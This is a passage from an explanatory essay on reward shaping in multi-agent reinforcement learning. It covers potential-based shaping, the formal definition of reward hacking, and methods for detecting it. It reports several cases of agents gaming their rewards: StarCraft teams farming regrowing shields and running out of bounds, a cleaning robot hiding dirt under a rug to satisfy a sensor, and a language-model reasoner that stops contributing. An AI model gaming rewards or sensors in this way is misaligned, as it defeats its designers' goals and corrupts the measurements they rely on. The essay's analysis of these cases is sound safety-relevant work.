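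For example, suppose Agent 1 chooses between two plans. Plan A earns the team 10, with a 20% share for Agent 1, and plan B earns the team 8, with an 80% share. The proof adds Agent 1's share to the original reward, so Agent 1 gets $10+2=12$ for plan A and $8+6.4=14.4$ for plan B. It therefore chooses plan B, which earns the team 2 less than plan A.

The example also refutes a second claim, that training on the shares moves each agent's policy in the same direction as training on the original return. Here, training on the original return favours plan A, while training on the share favours plan B. The claim would hold if each agent received a fixed fraction of the return, but the proof shows only that the fraction lies between 0 and 1, and it can differ between episodes.

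Adding the agents' rewards back together avoids the problem. Without discounting, the combined reward totals exactly $R(\tau)$ over an episode, so VDN or QMIX could train on it without changing the team's goal. If rewards are discounted, however, moving reward to earlier steps can change the relative value of short and long episodes.

The 2024 experiments used one StarCraft-style battle of five units against six. The method did better than other ways of dividing the return, but not as well as the game's hand-made reward for damage and kills. The reward network trained on 2,000 episodes before the agents used it. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) improves the network, adds football tasks and reports faster, more stable learning than two earlier methods with MAPPO. It repeats the claim about potential-based shaping, with the same flaw in the proof.

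### What the two safeguards cost

A potential needs only one training run, but someone has to get every detail of the bonus right, including what happens when an agent leaves. The model that supplies the potential can also require a lot of computation. In MARS-RA, training took up to 30 hours instead of 16, and consulting the model at every decision would require up to 19 million comparisons in a run with four robots. Even a perfect potential on states does not change the two hunters' situation.

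Selection can find a bonus that makes the hunters attack, but it requires training a complete team for every candidate. Urgun and Gungor limited the computation by training each team for only 21 iterations, which may favour rewards that help early over rewards that lead to better teamwork later. The candidates must also score differently under the original reward. In a task like the foraging game, where unshaped QMIX succeeded in one episode in a thousand, a first set of poor programs might all score close to zero, leaving the language model little to improve on.

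Designers can combine these safeguards. They could have a language model write potentials and still use the original reward to choose among them, with the unshaped reward as one of the candidates. If the hunters need a bonus that isn't based on a potential, the selected team can finish training on the original reward, as in the curricula and in Tang and colleagues' method of trying random rewards.

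## When does a changed reward make the team pursue something else?

Adding 2 to the team reward for each hunter who chooses Catch makes VDN learn the joint catch, but it can also make the hunters keep choosing Catch when there is nothing to catch. A designer who tests them only beside the animal will see the bonus working and miss this problem.

### Hunting where there is no prey

Now add an empty field, where each attempt to catch something tires a hunter and costs the team 1. The hunters can stay there for ever. These are the team rewards for one step in the field:

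| | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunters attempt a catch | −2 | 2 |
| One hunter attempts a catch | −1 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the hunters should do nothing in the field. With the bonus, they do best when both attempt a catch at every step, which gains 2 under the changed reward but loses 2 under the original one. VDN learns this easily because an attempt adds the same amount whatever the partner does, so a sum of scores fits the table exactly.

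The bonus can also draw the hunters away from the animal. Suppose they first choose between the animal, where the game ends after one round, and an empty field, where it never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, hunting in the field forever is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$ under the changed reward, while the joint catch is worth $8+4=12$. A learner that values both options correctly therefore goes to the field, where its return under the original reward is −20 instead of 8.

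Adjusting the size of the bonus doesn't help, because VDN needs a bonus above 4/3 beside the animal, and any bonus above 1 gives attempts in the field a positive net reward. The designer could instead give the bonus only when there is an animal to catch. Attempts in the field would then earn −1 again, and a lone attack on the animal would still earn −10.

The hunters can't gain by repeatedly collecting a bonus if the designer defines it as a difference in potential, here 0.9 times the new potential minus the old one. Suppose the potential is twice the number of attempts the hunters have made so far. When both make their first attempt, the potential rises from 0 to 4 and the bonus is $0.9\times 4=3.6$. Their second attempts raise the potential from 4 to 8, but the bonus is only $0.9\times 8-4=3.2$. The bonus falls to 0 by the tenth step and is negative after that. If the hunters keep making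 attempts forever, the discounted bonuses add up to zero, so their total is the original −20.

But potential-based shaping preserves only the goal set by the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a single simulated robot to maximise the number of cells that a cheap sensor read as clean. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a potential-based bonus guided it towards the dirt and the bin. The robot ended with 23 of a possible 24 points on the sensor but had delivered no dirt to the bin.

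### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of joint policy $\pi$ under the original reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its return under the changed one. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

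Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the return under the changed reward and lowers it under the original. In the hunters' game, $\pi$ could be the joint catch, with a return of 12 under the changed reward and 8 under the original, and $\pi'$ could be endless hunting in the field, with returns of 20 and −20. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the changed return can lower the original one.

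Few changes meet this standard. If policies may randomise freely, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Dividing the hunters' penalty by ten keeps the three rewards in the same order, so the change is unhackable for hunters who never randomise. But if each hunter independently attacks half the time, their average original reward is $8/4-12/2=-4$, which is worse than staying away. After the change it is $8/4-1.2/2=1.4$, which is better.

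The theorem still applies to policies that are nearly deterministic, or nearly the best under one of the rewards, so looking only at well-trained teams doesn't avoid the problem. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there is always a changed reward that is unhackable, isn't constant across the policies and doesn't rank them exactly as the original does.

A goal-preserving change can therefore be hackable. With the penalty divided by ten, the joint catch is still the best joint policy, so a team that learns it also does best under the original reward. But a team that stops learning halfway may do worse under the original reward than when it started. An unhackable change can also fail to preserve the goal. A reward that is the same for every outcome is unhackable, but it gives the team no reason to prefer the joint catch.

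Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that training might never reach. Two rewards can therefore be hackable even if no team ever exploits the difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers a comparison the designer is likely to care about.

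### Hacking or a failure to learn?

To tell reward hacking from a failure to learn, the designer can compare what the team does with what it was meant to do, using the reward it trained on:

| Training reward | Behaviour | Return in training | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stay away (learned) | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Joint catch (intended) | 8 | 8 |
| With bonus | Hunt in the empty field (learned) | 20 | −20 |
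| With bonus | Joint catch (intended) | 12 | 8 |

In the first pair of rows, the intended behaviour would have earned more training reward than the learned behaviour, so the learner failed to find it. In the second pair, the learned behaviour earns more, so the designer has to change the reward.

A team can have both problems. If the designer removes the bonus, the hunters stop attacking empty space, but hunters trained with VDN on random play still won't attack the animal.

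### Paying for handoffs

In the kitchens of Overcooked, good teams often pass ingredients to one another, so it seems natural to reward them for it. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tried this with teams of three. They paid a bonus whenever one agent put down an item and another picked it up shortly afterwards, and trained the teams with MAPPO. These are the average task scores over 12 training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

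| Kitchen | No added bonus | Handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 |

A complete soup is worth 34 points in this scoring, including points for adding onions and picking up the finished soup, so the score in Pipeline fell from about three soups' worth to less than one and a half. The drops are roughly four and three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

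According to Sheng and Paleja, some teams got stuck swapping items back and forth while others largely ignored the bonus, which would account for the wide spread. They call the swapping a poor local optimum. If it is also a poor local optimum under the shaped reward, a team that cooked and made handoffs along the way would have earned more, and the result is partly a failure to learn. Settling this would require the teams' shaped returns, but Sheng and Paleja report only their task scores.

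Sheng and Paleja's own method rewards an agent when its action makes a teammate more likely to take a useful follow-up action within four steps. With this reward, the scores were 155.5 and 195.6. Agents could still farm this reward, but in typical play it adds only a few thousandths of a point per step, so the task reward soon outweighs it.

### Penalties that slow the work

A penalty can lower task performance without changing which behaviour is best. In Ritz and colleagues' simulated factory, agents carry items between machines. The basic reward gives 1 for each finished task and subtracts 0.1 per step. A fuller version also subtracts 0.2 for using a wrong machine, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths and 0.4 for a collision.

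With four independent learners, the penalties reduced violations without making the task take longer. With eight agents, the penalties again reduced violations, but independent learners, VDN and QMIX all needed more steps to finish. QMIX had the most violations under both rewards. VDN had fewer violations than the independent learners under the basic reward but more under the full reward. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

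The slowdown looks more like a failure to learn than a new goal. In this simulator, an agent that attempts a forbidden move stays where it is, and using the wrong machine has no effect. Violations waste time anyway, so a fast team has little reason to commit them.

A second experiment supports this reading. Ritz and colleagues phased in the penalties for wrong machines and collisions after 2,000 and 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes. The independent learners ended with nearly as few violations as under the full penalties from the start, and worked almost as fast as under the basic reward. Training ended on the same reward in both cases, so the slower agents, which were penalised from the start, can't have found the best policy for it. Early penalties probably discouraged exploration, as the miscoordination penalty does with the hunters. The delay helped QMIX less, and VDN finished only slightly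 sooner than with penalties from the start.

### Enemies worth more alive

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) states that the aim in the StarCraft benchmark is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also rewards damage. Before scaling, a team also gets 10 points for each kill and 200 for destroying the whole enemy team, according to *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022). Some enemy units have shields that grow back. A team that keeps the last such enemy alive gives up about 210 points, but it can make up for them by shooting away 210 points of regrown shield.

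*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this happening during training. Three ranged units faced five melee units with shields. The team soon won almost every battle, but then its win rate fell and became unstable while its average return climbed quickly. The best plan under this reward would be to repeatedly attack the shields for reward during most of the battle and still win before time ran out, so some of the losses may have come from bad timing.

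Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's developers, reports the same behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*. The collection describes the exploit as patched, but it still appeared in the 2021 experiments, so any earlier patch must have been incomplete.

Other cases in the collection involve loopholes in the environment. In early StarCraft experiments with no shaping reward, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's own fairly competent program then took over and fought the battle, so the team's results kept improving and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The developers changed how the boundary worked. In a game of hide-and-seek between two teams, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it until the researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

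Agents can also team up against a learner that they are supposed to train. In a method called PAIRED, one learner sets the conditions of a task for two others. It and the first of the two both earn more the further the first outscores the second. This reward is meant to produce tasks that are difficult but possible. When researchers applied PAIRED to a simulated robot, the learner that set the conditions appeared to recognise which of the two it was facing and applied stronger forces to the second. This widened the gap, but the training didn't work. The researchers did not establish how it told the two apart.

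### When one language model stops contributing

A designer can change what the team pursues without changing the reward, because the training formula may give the same reward more weight after some behaviours than others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trace such a problem in ReMA, a method that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems in two roles. A planner decides what to do next, a reasoner does the calculations, and the two take turns. Only the final answer earns a reward.

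As training went on, the reasoner often returned blank messages or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues hid a message from the model and recorded how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. The reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

Sunehag and colleagues' lazy football player stopped shooting because its attempts lowered the team's average. Zhang and colleagues point to a different cause. For each problem, the program samples several dialogues and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let $A$ be how far a dialogue is above that average and $T$ its number of turns. The formula divides each turn's contribution by $T$. Leaving aside clipping and other details, this gives the update

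$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{turn } t)=\frac{A}{T}\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{dialogue}).$$

The program therefore trains as if it had divided each dialogue's result by its number of turns. A success in two turns counts twice as much as a success in four turns. Dialogues with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so their successes count for more.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that the shorter of two failed dialogues is discouraged more strongly, although they state the opposite. With $A=-1$, the weight is −1/2 for a two-turn dialogue and −1/4 for a four-turn one. The bias towards short dialogues therefore holds for successes but reverses for failures, and its overall direction depends on the mix of the two.

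The often-quoted drop in accuracy is small. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% in the two roles before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%. But the same model trained to work alone reached 55.1%, so the second role lowered accuracy on balance.

Removing the division by $T$, rewarding influential messages and letting the reasoner discard its earlier work together raised the average to 58.4%. When Zhang and colleagues restored the division and kept the other two changes, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the influence reward instead lowered it to 45.3%, so the division was only part of the problem. The influence reward also needs monitoring, because a message can change what the partner writes next without improving the answer.

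A shared final reward can encourage one model to rely on the other. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparing the team's result with the result it would have had without a given agent. This is a difference reward where the default action is absence. The method often improved the performance of two-agent teams, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

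### Finding out what the team has learned

The easiest check is to score the team on the unchanged reward throughout training. One early test isn't enough, because the StarCraft team won nearly every battle before it began to farm shields. A designer who saves copies of the team can return to the best earlier version if the score on the unchanged reward drops.

That score can mislead when the original reward or the environment has a flaw. The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds were winning, and only examining their behaviour revealed how. The designer should therefore also measure the intended behaviour directly, for example by counting animals caught or soups served, or by checking who controls the units. For language models, hiding one agent's messages shows whether the other agent uses them.

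Some exploits can be found before training. In the hunters' game with the field, each hunter has three actions in either place, and so nine deterministic policies. Together the two hunters have 81 combinations, which the choice of where to go doubles to 162 joint policies. A program can compute each joint policy's return under both rewards and list every pair of joint policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues released software for analysing policy rankings in small environments. The method doesn't scale, since ten places would give two hunters about 3.5 billion joint policies.

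In a larger task, the designer can write a few policies by hand and compare their scores. Before training the cleaning robot, Osei tested a policy that hid dirt and one that delivered it on 20 random layouts. The hiding policy averaged 24.0 on the sensor and made no deliveries, while the delivering policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries out of a possible four. The sensor therefore did not favour delivering dirt over hiding it.

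A similar test could have revealed the problem in Overcooked in advance. Agents can hand over an item at most once every two steps, so two agents passing one back and forth could make 200 handoffs in a 400-step episode. A bonus of just over half a point per handoff would earn them more than the 105 points that teams without the bonus earned in Pipeline, if we ignore the handoffs that normal cooking involves.

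To find out what an added reward term caused, the designer can train a new team without it, using the same settings and several random seeds. The Overcooked comparison uses this method. Continuing to train the existing team without the term is not an equivalent test, because the team may keep habits it learned from the term.

### When the designer wants a different objective

A lower score on the original reward can be acceptable, because that reward may leave out something the designer cares about. In Ritz and colleagues' factory, agents are supposed to stand still while an emergency signal is on, but the simulator lets them keep moving, which gets the work done sooner. A team rewarded only for finished tasks and speed can therefore be expected to keep moving. Ritz and colleagues deliberately change the best policy with a penalty of 1 for each violation. The penalty for lost units in CURO's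 StarCraft experiments likewise covers something the default reward leaves out.

The formal definition of hackability is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which reward is right. If the factory's basic reward and its penalised version rank two policies in opposite order, each is hackable with respect to the other. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to everything its designer values. On that view, keeping the original reward is as much a choice of objective as changing it. The designer has to decide before training which measure represents the goal. Otherwise, the designer can too easily explain away any drop in performance as intended.

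It also helps to express the weights in terms of extra steps. In the factory, a collision reduces an agent's reward as much as four extra steps do, and moving during an emergency reduces it as much as ten. People who run a factory can judge whether those ratios are sensible, even if they know nothing about reinforcement learning. Ritz and colleagues report steps and violations separately, so readers can see how much speed the team gave up and how much compliance it gained.
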